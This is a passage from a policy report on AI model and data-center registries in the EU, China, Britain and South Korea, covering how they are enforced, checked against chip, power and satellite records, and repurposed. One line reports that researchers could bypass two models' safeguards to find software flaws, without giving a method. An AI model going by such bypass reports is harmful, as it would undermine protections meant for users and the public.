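The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company could yet use. The exemption fits less well if the developer was testing a model it already sold in Europe, because that testing didn't come before marketing. If the lawyers won on unreleased models, the Commission would hear about a large model before its training had finished, but could do little about how the company tested it until it was on sale. An American registry would have the same gap if its duties began at release.

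A list of models contributed little to this, since the Commission could identify OpenAI without one. The Commission benefited more from being able to require an answer after it found the voluntary documents unsatisfactory. Acting on the answers takes staff, however, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

### The separate database of high-risk systems

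The AI Act also creates a true registry, but for uses of AI rather than frontier models. Suppose Halden wants to sell European employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act treats most AI systems used in hiring and other sensitive areas as "high-risk", so Halden would have to register itself and the tool before selling it. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the information required, including the tool's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is on sale, its instructions, and a declaration that it meets the Act's requirements.

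Public authorities must register their own use of such systems and summarize the expected effects on people's rights. Private employers don't have to, so a rejected applicant could learn from the database that Halden's tool exists but not which companies use it.

The European Commission's *Article 71* makes most entries public and searchable. The exceptions include some of the uses citizens might most want to check. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a secure section open only to the Commission and certain national authorities, according to Springlex's *Article 49 Registration*. Safety systems for electricity, water and road traffic go into national databases, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

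A company can also decide that a system used in a sensitive area is not high-risk if the system does only a minor task there, but it must still register that conclusion. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement to reduce paperwork. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that EU legislators adopted in 2026, kept the requirement but deleted two fields from the entry, including a short explanation of why the company thought it qualified. The entry will still identify the legal exception, but outsiders will have much less information for checking the company's judgment. Companies also have a stronger incentive to judge in their own favor here than in any other part of the database.

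The same amendment delayed most duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on August 2, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, such as Halden's hiring tool. Systems built into products have until August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, says the delay for stand-alone systems includes registration in the database. This makes sense because an entry has to include a declaration of compliance with requirements that don't apply yet.

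The amendment did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The EU therefore gained the power to question the largest developers in August 2026 but postponed its register of everyday systems by 16 months.

### Energy reports from European data centers

European data centers report under a different law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023. Sites that meet its 500 kW threshold must report by May 15 each year, covering the previous calendar year. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

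Operators covered by a March 2024 Commission regulation must report information about their data centers to a European database. They give each site's name, location, owner and operator, and its installed IT power, floor area, electricity and water use, renewable energy, waste heat, and server and storage capacity. Officials use these figures to calculate efficiency ratios, such as total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computers. Operators don't have to name their tenants or say whether anyone is training a model.

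The public sees almost none of this data for individual sites. The database publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU, and the regulation requires officials to treat each data center's figures as confidential commercial information. The size categories are also so broad that the top one, which starts at 10 MW, would group Corrie's site with one forty times larger.

This secrecy is hard to reconcile with the directive, which requires member states to make operators publish much of the same information themselves, except for trade secrets and confidential material. If an operator can call its electricity use a trade secret, the exception removes most of what local residents would want to know. The secrecy does prevent saboteurs from using the database to choose a target and competitors from using it to find Corrie's capacity. But a town that wants to know how much water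 the site uses will have to ask Corrie or the water company.

In 2026 the European Commission proposed new rules on disclosing data centers' energy and water efficiency. The proposal went into a two-month scrutiny period, according to DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers*. During that period, the European Parliament and the member states can normally reject a measure of this type but not rewrite it.

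Efficiency figures would help customers compare suppliers and would pressure wasteful operators. The figures are much less useful for finding large training runs, because efficiency is a ratio and doesn't show a site's size. A 1 MW site and a 1,000 MW site can both use 1.2 units of electricity for every unit that reaches their computers.

### How a Chinese filing becomes permission to launch

China's filing system began with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. Rules that took effect in March 2022 require companies to file if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities." An earlier regulation defines that phrase to cover forums, chat groups, live streaming and other services through which people can express opinions to the public or organize to act together. Companies report the algorithm's type and purpose to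 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and submit an assessment of its risks.

The regulator is open about its interest in public opinion. The 2022 rules require companies to promote "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", and rules for generative AI from August 2023 require services to uphold "core socialist values" and bar them from producing content that could incite people to overthrow the state. The filing requirement therefore depends on whether a service could influence many people, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

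Under the 2022 rules, a company could launch first and file within ten working days. The 2023 rules require companies with public-facing generative services to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms, and regulators developed a second, more demanding filing for the models behind those services. A company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the model before passing the application to Beijing. In practice, the company waits for approval before opening the service to the public. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but couldn't offer it to everyone until August 31, after officials had cleared it and several competitors.

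A technical standard from February 2024 gives a good idea of what officials examine. It lists 31 risks, starting with political ones such as undermining national unity, and also including discrimination, infringement of copyright and breaches of privacy. The company has to:

- check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable;
- put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90%;
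- show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse;
- show that it refuses no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions.

The permitted questions in the last test cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so to pass, a company's chatbot has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way rather than avoid politics altogether.

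A developer that builds an app on another developer's approved model completes a simpler registration with a local office and must tell users which model the app uses. The regulator counted 302 fully filed generative AI services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. These counts exclude the thousands of entries in the older algorithm register. Officials publish the names of approved services and the companies behind them, but not the risk assessments and test results.

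Failing to file an algorithm under China's 2022 rules carries a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The stronger pressure to comply is that companies can't lawfully offer an unapproved chatbot to the Chinese public.

The system has a large gap for a government worried about catastrophic risk, because the generative AI rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. If Halden were a Chinese company, it could train the country's most capable model and use it internally for a year without filing, while a chatbot that writes greetings for an online shop would have to go through the process before release.

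China's change between 2022 and 2023 gives some support to the fear that a registry will become a licensing system. Officials moved the filing from after launch to before it in under two years, and much of the approval process grew out of administrative practice and technical standards. But the Chinese regulator already had broad power over online content, which an American registry agency would lack.

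### British and South Korean rules

Britain treats data centers as essential services, alongside hospitals and power stations. In September 2024 the government declared them critical national infrastructure, which gave them official support in emergencies but didn't require them to report anything. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, adds a legal duty to report. As introduced, it covers sites with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators must identify themselves to the regulator, a role led by Ofcom, the communications regulator. They must also report a serious incident within 24 hours and send fuller details within 72. Ministers would set most of the detail in regulations after the bill passes.

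The British approach would give officials an emergency contact for each large site, which is one of the most useful things a facility registry can hold. Officials still wouldn't know what the chips were being used for. Corrie would report a cyberattack that shut down its cooling, but not a tenant's plan to train a frontier model.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is closer to the European law. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce their risks and send the results to the science ministry. Foreign companies above certain revenue or user thresholds must appoint a representative in Korea whom the ministry can contact. A company unsure whether its product counts as "high-impact" can ask the ministry to decide.

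The Korean law doesn't require anyone to register a model or wait for approval. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so a large developer that ignored the law in 2026 would mainly have risked its reputation.

### Comparing authority, publicity, approval and reuse

| System | Source of authority | What the public sees | From filing to approval | Limits on reuse |
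|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic-risk models | AI Act | A list of models, minus confidential details | No approval needed; the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model | Each request states its purpose; a confidentiality article protects the answers |
| EU, high-risk systems | AI Act | Most entries, but not those for policing and borders | Registration before sale; officials don't approve the entry | Few for public entries; restricted access to the rest |
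| EU, data centers | Energy Efficiency Directive and a Commission regulation | National and EU totals | None | Figures for each site are confidential |
| China, generative AI | Rules issued by the internet regulator and other agencies | Names of services and companies | Officials test and clear a service before launch | Officials must keep trade secrets, but may use filings widely within the state |
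| Britain, data centers | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Very little | None | Regulators may share information with police and security agencies |
| South Korea, very large models | AI Basic Act and a presidential decree | Very little | None | Mainly general secrecy rules for officials |

A reporting duty has a firmer basis in a statute than in an agency's own rules, but legislators can still change it. EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules less than two years after the Act took effect. They needed a public vote to do so, while Chinese regulators could tighten their filing process by changing a standard.

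How much a government publishes is also a poor guide to how much it controls. China publishes the name of every generative AI service it clears, and its system is the strictest of the six. The European data center database reveals almost nothing about any one site and gives officials no power to decide whether the site may operate.

The rules on reuse are the least developed part of all these systems, and they mostly protect companies from their competitors. Under the EU's rules on proceedings, anyone who obtains documents from the Commission's case file may use them only for that case or related ones, but this restriction binds the company under investigation and its advisers, not the Commission. Chinese officials likewise must not leak a company's trade secrets, but the filing rules don't stop them from passing a risk assessment to another part of the government. If Halden filed in all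 of these places, it could be fairly confident that its reports would be kept from rivals, but much less confident about which officials would read them.

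## Enforcing the duty and checking the reports

The European data center scheme provides the best evidence so far of how companies respond to a new reporting duty. Sites with at least 500 kW of IT power had to file for the first time in 2024. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counted filings from 770 data centers by June 2025, about 35% of the estimated 2,199 in the EU. The share of sites that filed was 73% in Germany, 50% in France, 13% in Italy and 7% in Sweden. Six countries supplied no usable data.

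The real compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many sites the law covers. The estimate of 2,199 came mainly from Data Center Map, a commercial directory that relies on owners to list their sites, and it includes sites too small to report. Only 608 filings came from sites known to exceed 500 kW. If those were all the sites required to report, about 72% of the estimated sites would fall below the threshold. That seems unlikely, since at most about a fifth of the sites that filed were below it. But the 35% figure covers a new scheme's first year. InfoEUROPA's *Eficiencia energética de los centros de datos en la UE* (2026) lists another Commission report on data centers' efficiency, issued in September 2026.

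Many filings had gaps or obvious errors. About 6% gave no valid figure for installed IT power, the number that determines whether a site has to report. Another 9% gave none for water. In the first year, the rules let operators omit water and energy figures if they explained why, but not the figure for installed power.

The analysts also divided each site's annual electricity use by its capacity to see how many hours it would have run at full load. Some sites came out above the 8,760 hours in a year. The averages also look wrong, because the average site reported 17,075 kW of installed IT power, but its IT equipment drew only about 1,760 kW over the year. The medians are much closer together, so a few owners probably entered the wrong units. Overall, the analysts considered about 77% of the filings reliable.

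Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that worries about confidentiality compromised the next round of filings, in 2025. The Netherlands published its data first and more openly than any other member state, which made the persistent errors visible.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The Commission's analysts received entries that identified sites only by country, so they couldn't compare a filing with a particular building. Reporters who might have made that comparison asked all 27 member states for the full data. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes how the Commission resisted, and the reporters complained to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. A government can reasonably withhold sites' figures from the public, but it should tell the people checking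 those figures which sites they describe.

The Commission is now trying to make filing more attractive. Its March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), would tighten the reporting timetable, drop some figures that operators struggled to supply and automatically give each reporting site an efficiency label. The Commission formally proposed the rating scheme in September, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The label would benefit efficient sites that file, but it could discourage operators of inefficient sites from filing.

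### Why reports go missing

Halden AI might fail to file because it thinks it doesn't have to. Suppose it estimates that training a model took 9 × 10^25 operations, just under a threshold of 10^26, but leaves out the work it repeated after several crashes. Officials would receive no filing and have no reason to ask for one.

A simple remedy is to make every developer above half the threshold file a one-page statement showing its calculation. This would add a few forms each year and give officials a number to check. It would also make deliberate evasion riskier, because a false figure on a government form is easier to prosecute than a debatable reading of the law.

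The owner and the tenant of a data center can each leave the report to the other. Colocation sites, which rent out space and power for customers' own machines, made up 54% of the data centers in the first European reporting round. According to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, guidance from the industry's trade association, EUDCA, their operators must report the capacity of this equipment even though they neither own it nor have access to it. To partly solve this, the rules at first required capacity figures only for newly installed equipment. Operators' contracts also often stop them from sharing customers' data, according to the European Commission study.

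A registry should ask each company for information from its own records. Corrie Hosting could report the site's power supply and the names of its large tenants, and Halden, one of those tenants, could report its chips and training runs. Halden would give Corrie the receipt number from its filing, and Corrie would enter it on its own form. If Halden hadn't filed, that field would be blank, and officials would know to call Halden.

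Many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data for the first round of reporting, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. Companies that run data centers for their own use may also be slower to file than those that sell space. Uptime Institute found in 2024, after the deadline had passed, that only three of the 80 Dutch sites that had reported were run for a company's own use.

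A foreign developer with no office or assets in the country can ignore the form, and officials may have no practical way to collect a fine.

Some reports are true but useless. Estonia sent figures for three data centers as ranges instead of exact numbers, and the Commission's analysts had to leave them out. Halden could similarly write that its model is for "general assistance" and that it passed "internal evaluations". Forms should ask for named tests, scores and units where possible.

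### Fines, inspections and whistleblowers

A daily fine is the easiest penalty to administer. Officials only have to show that a company had a duty to file and missed the deadline, and the company can stop the fine by filing. Choosing the amount is harder. McKernon and colleagues point out that both small academic teams and companies with immense resources have released models, so a fine that would ruin a small team could be trivial to a large company. They recommend either daily fines or fines based on annual turnover, with larger penalties for serious or repeated violations.

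Their examples of penalties that are large relative to turnover include $2.3 billion for Pfizer (about 4.6%), which had promoted drugs for unapproved uses, and $4.3 billion for Volkswagen (about 1.9%), which had installed software to cheat emissions tests. Neither case suggests that a court would accept a penalty that large for filing a form late. Large fines are easier to justify for deliberate lies. They also cost the government more to impose, because a company facing a billion-dollar penalty will spend years contesting it.

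Turnover is also a poor basis for fining a laboratory with no sales, because 3% of its turnover is zero. The EU's AI Act avoids this by setting a fixed sum as an alternative maximum. A sensible American law would combine a modest daily fine for late reports with a much larger penalty for false ones, and set a fixed alternative maximum for the larger penalty too.

Either kind of fine depends on officials finding the violation. If Halden faces a $10 million fine but has a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected cost is $500,000, which it might prefer to revealing its plans.

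Inspection raises that chance. If Corrie's 25 MW site were full of Nvidia GB200s in racks of 72, it would have about 165 racks, and an inspector could count them in a morning. Finding out what the chips had been doing would take much longer, because the inspector would need usage logs and someone able to interpret them. The American program for dangerous pathogens carries out nearly one inspection per registered laboratory each year. A registry of a few dozen large sites could afford a similar rate of inspection, but one covering every site above 1 MW probably couldn't.

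Employees are the most likely source of information about a model that has never been released. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that Halden had undercounted its training compute might not be covered, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A registry statute should protect anyone who reports a false or missing filing, including contractors and Corrie's staff.

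Rewarding whistleblowers would help less unless the fines were large. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million. Even 30% of a year of New York's daily fines would be about $110,000, which is not much for an engineer who might never work at a leading laboratory again.

### Making buyers check the registry

Hadfield's proposal would rely mainly on customers to enforce the duty. McKernon and colleagues compare it to rules that make banks identify their customers, pharmacies check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription, and employers check that workers may legally work. Their version, together with Hadfield's suggestions about checks during use, would work roughly like this:

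1. Halden registers its model and receives a unique number and a digital certificate. The number goes on a searchable public list, while most of the filing stays confidential.
2. Before a bank buys access to the model, it looks up the number. It would probably also have Halden guarantee in the contract that the registration is valid.
3. The bank's software keeps checking the registration while it uses the model, possibly every time it sends a request.
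4. If officials discover a serious enough danger, they suspend the entry. The next check fails, and the bank's software stops using the model.
5. A business that carries on anyway faces a fine based on how much it used the model and, for large companies, on its turnover.

McKernon and colleagues would give buyers 6 to 12 months to learn the rules and would not try to prosecute ordinary people who use a chatbot.

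The scheme's biggest advantage is that it reaches developers in other countries, who can ignore an American fine but would find it hard to accept losing every law-abiding American business customer. The government also wouldn't need many auditors, because thousands of buyers would have their own reasons to check.

However, a valid number doesn't prove much about the model behind it. Hadfield notes that outsiders can't easily tell which model a company has routed a request to. Halden could therefore show the bank a valid number for one model and use another to answer the bank's questions. Employment checks have a similar weakness. A 2009 evaluation for the US government estimated that E-Verify, the federal system for checking workers, cleared about half of the unauthorized workers it screened, largely because they used other people's identities.

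The buyer also has to know whether a model needs a registration number. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee that their models are either registered or below the threshold. If a model isn't on the list, the bank would have to rely on the developer's own judgment, which is how models get left off the list. The one-page statement for models near the threshold would also help, because the public list could include those models and mark them as exempt.

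Checking the registry at every request would stop a suspended model within seconds. But if the registry's computers went down for an hour, every business would either lose its AI tools or have to run them without checking. The checks could also show the government which companies used which models and how often.

In 2025, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues security certificates to websites, shut down its service for checking individual certificates, mainly because the checks could reveal which sites people visited. It now relies on published lists of canceled certificates and also offers certificates that last only six days. An AI registry could likewise issue certificates that expire after 24 hours. A suspension could then take up to a day to take full effect, but officials wouldn't see individual requests, and a brief registry outage would do no harm.

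Suspending a popular model would be very disruptive. A hospital might use it to summarize patients' records, and the bank might use it to detect fraud. Officials should be able to take smaller steps first, such as stopping new sales or suspending one dangerous feature, and to give essential services time to switch. Halden should get a prompt hearing, before the suspension if possible and within days if not. Officials could also use the threat of suspension for political ends, which is another reason to define the grounds for it narrowly.

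### Open weights and internal use

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If the bank uses such a model through a cloud company, the scheme can still work, because the cloud company can check the registration and cut off access. If the bank downloads the file and runs it on its own machines, nothing makes the software contact the registry. A law could still require the bank to check the registration, and a large bank would probably comply, but a criminal with the same file would not.

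Modified copies of a model make enforcement harder. A registry could identify the original file by a digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Officials would have to decide whether thousands of altered versions share the original's registration, and whether suspending the original suspends them all.

Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check models they download for internal use, and says open models don't currently count as frontier models because they are considerably smaller than GPT-4. Judged by training compute, the size claim was already doubtful in 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Meta reports using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train that model, nearly twice the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. Since nobody can recall a downloaded file, developers should register a powerful open model well before release, while officials still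 have time to raise concerns.

Buyer checks don't cover a model that Halden uses only inside the company, because it has no buyer. The closest substitute is a check by data center operators such as Corrie. A law could make them verify that a tenant has registered before renting it enough chips for a frontier training run. That would cover developers that rent, but not those that own their data centers, as xAI does. To check those developers, officials would need inspections, whistleblowers and outside evidence.

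### Checking reports against chips, power and satellite images

Tax collection shows how much a second source of information can help. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport about 6% of income that someone else also reports to the agency, such as dividends, and about 55% of income that others rarely report. A registry should therefore compare companies' filings with records the companies don't control.

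| Record | What officials can learn | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers' sales | How many chips the registry fails to account for | Resale, storage, and companies that design their own chips |
| Grid connection requests | A site's location and planned size, often years before it opens | Speculative or duplicate requests; power generated on site |
| Building and air-quality permits | Floor area, generators and the applicant's name | Shell companies; plans that nobody builds |
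| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, cooling capacity and whether equipment is running | Small sites in ordinary buildings; unfamiliar equipment |
| Data center operators' invoices | Which tenants rented chips, and for how long | Developers that own their data centers |

Chip sales work best as a check on the whole registry. Suppose suppliers delivered a million H100s to American customers and operators reported only 700,000 at registered sites. The missing 300,000 would need about 420 MW, as much power as 17 sites the size of Corrie's. Some might be in warehouses or at sites below the threshold, but officials would know how many chips were missing. They would need separate figures from companies such as Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centers.

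Power records help to find particular sites, because utilities know which large data centers they supply. An owner can generate electricity on site instead, but generators need permits and give off heat. In 2025, xAI was running gas turbines at its Memphis data center and had applied for a permit for 15 of them. Thermal images published by the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, showed 33 giving off heat.

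Epoch AI built its public map of large data centers from satellite images and permits, without any legal powers. An official could easily use the same kinds of evidence to check a suspicious filing. If Corrie reported 10 MW but had enough cooling for 25 MW, the extra 15 MW could run about 10,700 H100s.

Such a mismatch is a good reason to send an inspector but not to impose a fine, because analysts can misread cooling equipment, as Epoch AI's analysts did at the Microsoft site in Wisconsin.

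The map is incomplete, so a compulsory registry could add many sites that outsiders haven't found. For sites already on the map, it would mainly add the tenants' names, the number of chips each one uses and the large training runs they plan. Officials who already have a good public map could therefore leave out much of the engineering detail and ask mainly for these facts.

Officials could also use tenants' names to check a developer's report. Suppose Halden reports training a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, but Corrie's invoices show Halden rented 80 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization, that is enough for about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Halden might explain that it used most of those hours to serve customers, and officials could then ask for the logs.

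None of these records can confirm a safety-test score. To check whether Halden's model really failed to help with a pathogen, someone has to rerun the test on the same version of the model.

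## How registry data and powers get turned to other uses

If officials can check a registry against invoices, building permits and chip sales, it is also more valuable to people who want to repurpose it. They may use the data, or the power behind it, for an end other than the one first stated. A later law can remove the data's confidentiality, another agency can obtain the records, or outsiders can steal them. Officials can also threaten to use the power without looking at any records, and a duty to inform the government can become a requirement to get its permission.

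### A later law lifts confidentiality

The 1940 US census recorded each person's name, address, race, age, citizenship and occupation. A 1929 law restricted the answers to statistical uses and let only sworn census employees see individual returns. It also barred officials from using the answers "to the detriment" of the people described.

The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer recount in *Discussion* how that promise ended. In 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence agencies drafted an amendment to open census returns to investigators. The census director, William Lane Austin, opposed it, and the administration dropped it, partly because people might have refused to answer the coming census. In early 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, started working on a repeal within days.

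Capt's bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House until the attack on Pearl Harbor. In March 1942 Congress put a similar provision into the Second War Powers Act, allowing the Commerce Secretary to give census records to any agency that wanted them "in connection with the conduct of the war". The provision covered information "now or hereafter" in the department's possession, so it applied to answers people had already given under the old promise.

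In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Census Bureau supplied them in seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The list also gave each person's age, sex, citizenship status and occupation, the Honolulu Advertiser reported. The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, cited a threat a man had allegedly made against President Roosevelt 17 months earlier. The disclosure was legal, but the bureau denied for decades that it had released names.

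The bureau had also given the army block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army force them out of their homes on the West Coast. The counts contained no names, so the confidentiality rules didn't cover them. An AI registry that published only totals could have a similar weakness, because if a county has one large data center, the county total is that site's figure.

The wartime provision also opened business records, so it is the closest precedent for a register of computing clusters. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) documents nine episodes between 1942 and 1945, and reports that agencies made at least 31 requests in one 96-day period. Five of the nine episodes concerned mailing lists, including one that the Treasury used to send war bond posters to shops. Others concerned production at individual plants. Businesses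 seem to have generally accepted these uses. Congress let the provision lapse in 1947.

In a major war, planners would probably ask for a list of large clusters within days, and many people would think they should have it. The harder question is who else would get it under the same clause. The Secret Service got its list under the same clause that helped the Treasury mail posters.

### Another agency obtains the records

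Officials can sometimes put collected data to new uses without a new law. The Federal Reports Act of 1942, which was meant to spare businesses from answering the same questions twice, let one agency pass confidential data to another if the second could have compelled the answers itself. Statistical agencies took this to mean sharing among themselves. The Justice Department argued that its subpoena power also qualified, and in 1958 its lawyers forced the Bureau of Mines to show them company records the bureau had collected under a pledge of confidentiality. Three years later, the department won a Supreme Court case over companies' own copies of their census forms. Congress reversed that result in 1962.

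Tax records are a recent example. Americans tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) their names, addresses, income and much else. A law passed after Watergate makes this information confidential, and community groups that sued the government cite decades of IRS assurances that it would not use the information for immigration enforcement, according to Thomson Reuters. But the law has exceptions, including one for certain non-tax criminal investigations.

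In 2025 the IRS agreed to use that exception to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE sent a file on about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses, and that the IRS disclosed 47,289. The law requires a request to include the taxpayer's address, but for about 90% of those disclosures, the IRS matched only the person's name and taxpayer number to its records. It checked the address ICE had supplied only for something that looked like a zip code. According to Thomson Reuters, a judge remarked that ICE could have written "Don't Care 12345" and still received an answer. The IRS later estimated that ICE's addresses might have been incomplete for under 5% of the people whose addresses it disclosed.

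In February 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement itself, because the law's text lets the IRS disclose an address in answer to a proper request. In September, it upheld an order blocking the procedure the IRS had used, which didn't require ICE to supply an address or restrict the data to officials "personally and directly engaged" in an investigation. One ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. The judges warned that officials who willfully disclose tax data illegally face "steep civil and criminal consequences", as FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports.

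A judge in Massachusetts separately barred ICE and its parent department from using the addresses, finding that ICE wasn't "organizationally capable" of keeping criminal investigations apart from civil enforcement. The government appealed that order too.

The confidentiality law clearly made a difference, since it stopped further sharing of this kind. But the IRS had already released the addresses in the summer of 2025, months before the first order against it in November. The February ruling may matter more to anyone drafting a registry law, because it means a large exchange of data can be lawful if the paperwork is right. If a statute let investigators see filings like Halden AI's for "any criminal investigation", an agency with enough staff could name every developer on the list and ask for all of their filings at once.

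### Outsiders break in

From 2007 until July 2023, American facilities holding more than set amounts of dangerous chemicals had to report them to the government. High-risk sites also submitted an assessment of their vulnerabilities and a security plan. According to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the files could contain addresses, quantities of each chemical, types of container, the location of security features, and details of fences, locks and alarms. Companies also sent people's names and dates of birth so that officials could check them for links to terrorism. The government limited access to authorized users and encrypted the database.

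In January 2024 an intruder got into a device that provided remote access to the system, installed a program for sending the device commands, and returned several times over two days. In a letter to companies, CISA (2024) said it had found no evidence that the intruder took data or got beyond the device, and that the intruder couldn't reach the encryption keys. It still warned everyone affected because it couldn't rule out improper access. Hackers have stolen data from other federal databases, as in the 2015 breach of the government's personnel records, and California exposed its charities' donor lists without being hacked.

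The reporting requirement had lapsed six months before the break-in, as TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* notes, but the government still held 16 years of companies' filings. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people whose names it had checked, so it had to ask the chemical companies to warn them. Collecting less had limited what a thief could take, but it also made it harder to warn the people affected.

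### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

Officials can get a result from a power without using it. In the clearest AI case, Anthropic sold its model Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to a chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

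Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA). In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I. That title lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and, much more ambitiously, force a company to accept contracts or allocate its "materials, services, and facilities". President Biden's 2023 reporting order had relied on section 705, which only lets the government gather information.

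Rozenshtein argues that this earlier order "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. Because one administration used the Act to make AI companies file reports, a company would find it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But a statute can cover an industry without authorizing every demand on it. If Hegseth wanted Claude without the contract's restrictions, government lawyers could call this the same product on different terms, and the Act's broad wording on allocation would help them. If he wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, that would look much more like an order for a new product. The Act doesn't clearly allow such orders, and Anthropic could also argue that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects.

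Without the reporting order, Anthropic could have argued that the Act does not cover AI, but that argument would probably have been weak, since a judge might well have applied the Act's broad definitions to AI anyway. Still, the order shows how a mild use of a law can make a harsher use easier to justify. As Rozenshtein points out, Republicans had called Biden's reporting rules "overreach". A Republican administration then threatened to use a far more coercive part of the same Act. A registry with its own statute would not give officials this particular precedent.

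The government had a serious reason for its demand, since a military that builds a supplier's model into its systems doesn't want the supplier deciding which lawful operations the model will support. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth used a different power and declared the company a supply chain risk. The Washington appeals court upheld one such designation in September by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military functions. A month earlier, a California judge had ruled on a parallel designation under a different law and called it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

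The threat didn't change Anthropic's position, but it could easily have worked on a smaller company. Jamie Baker, a former judge, observed that just having a power available can be enough to get an agreement. Such threats seldom reach a court, so nobody knows how often officials make them.

### From telling the government to asking it

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a private letter, it required a license before any foreign person could use them, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off that evening for everyone, including Americans.

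The letter followed a warning from another US company that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Users could then reportedly find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that officials had acted on their own assessment of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reported. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company said it supported a legal power to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process with clear rules.

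The law firm Mayer Brown says it is new for the department to treat using a model over the internet as an export. BIS had said in three published opinions that using cloud software this way is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. After two weeks, the department exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5, and it soon withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

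OpenAI had meanwhile shown the government its next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices then asked the company to limit the release so that officials could test the model's security before it spread more widely. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on June 26, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. The administration then cleared a wide release, which took place on July 9.

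OpenAI had agreed to all this voluntarily. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, but that going along with it was the best path to a broad release within weeks. When Kessler was later asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they don't follow the voluntary route.

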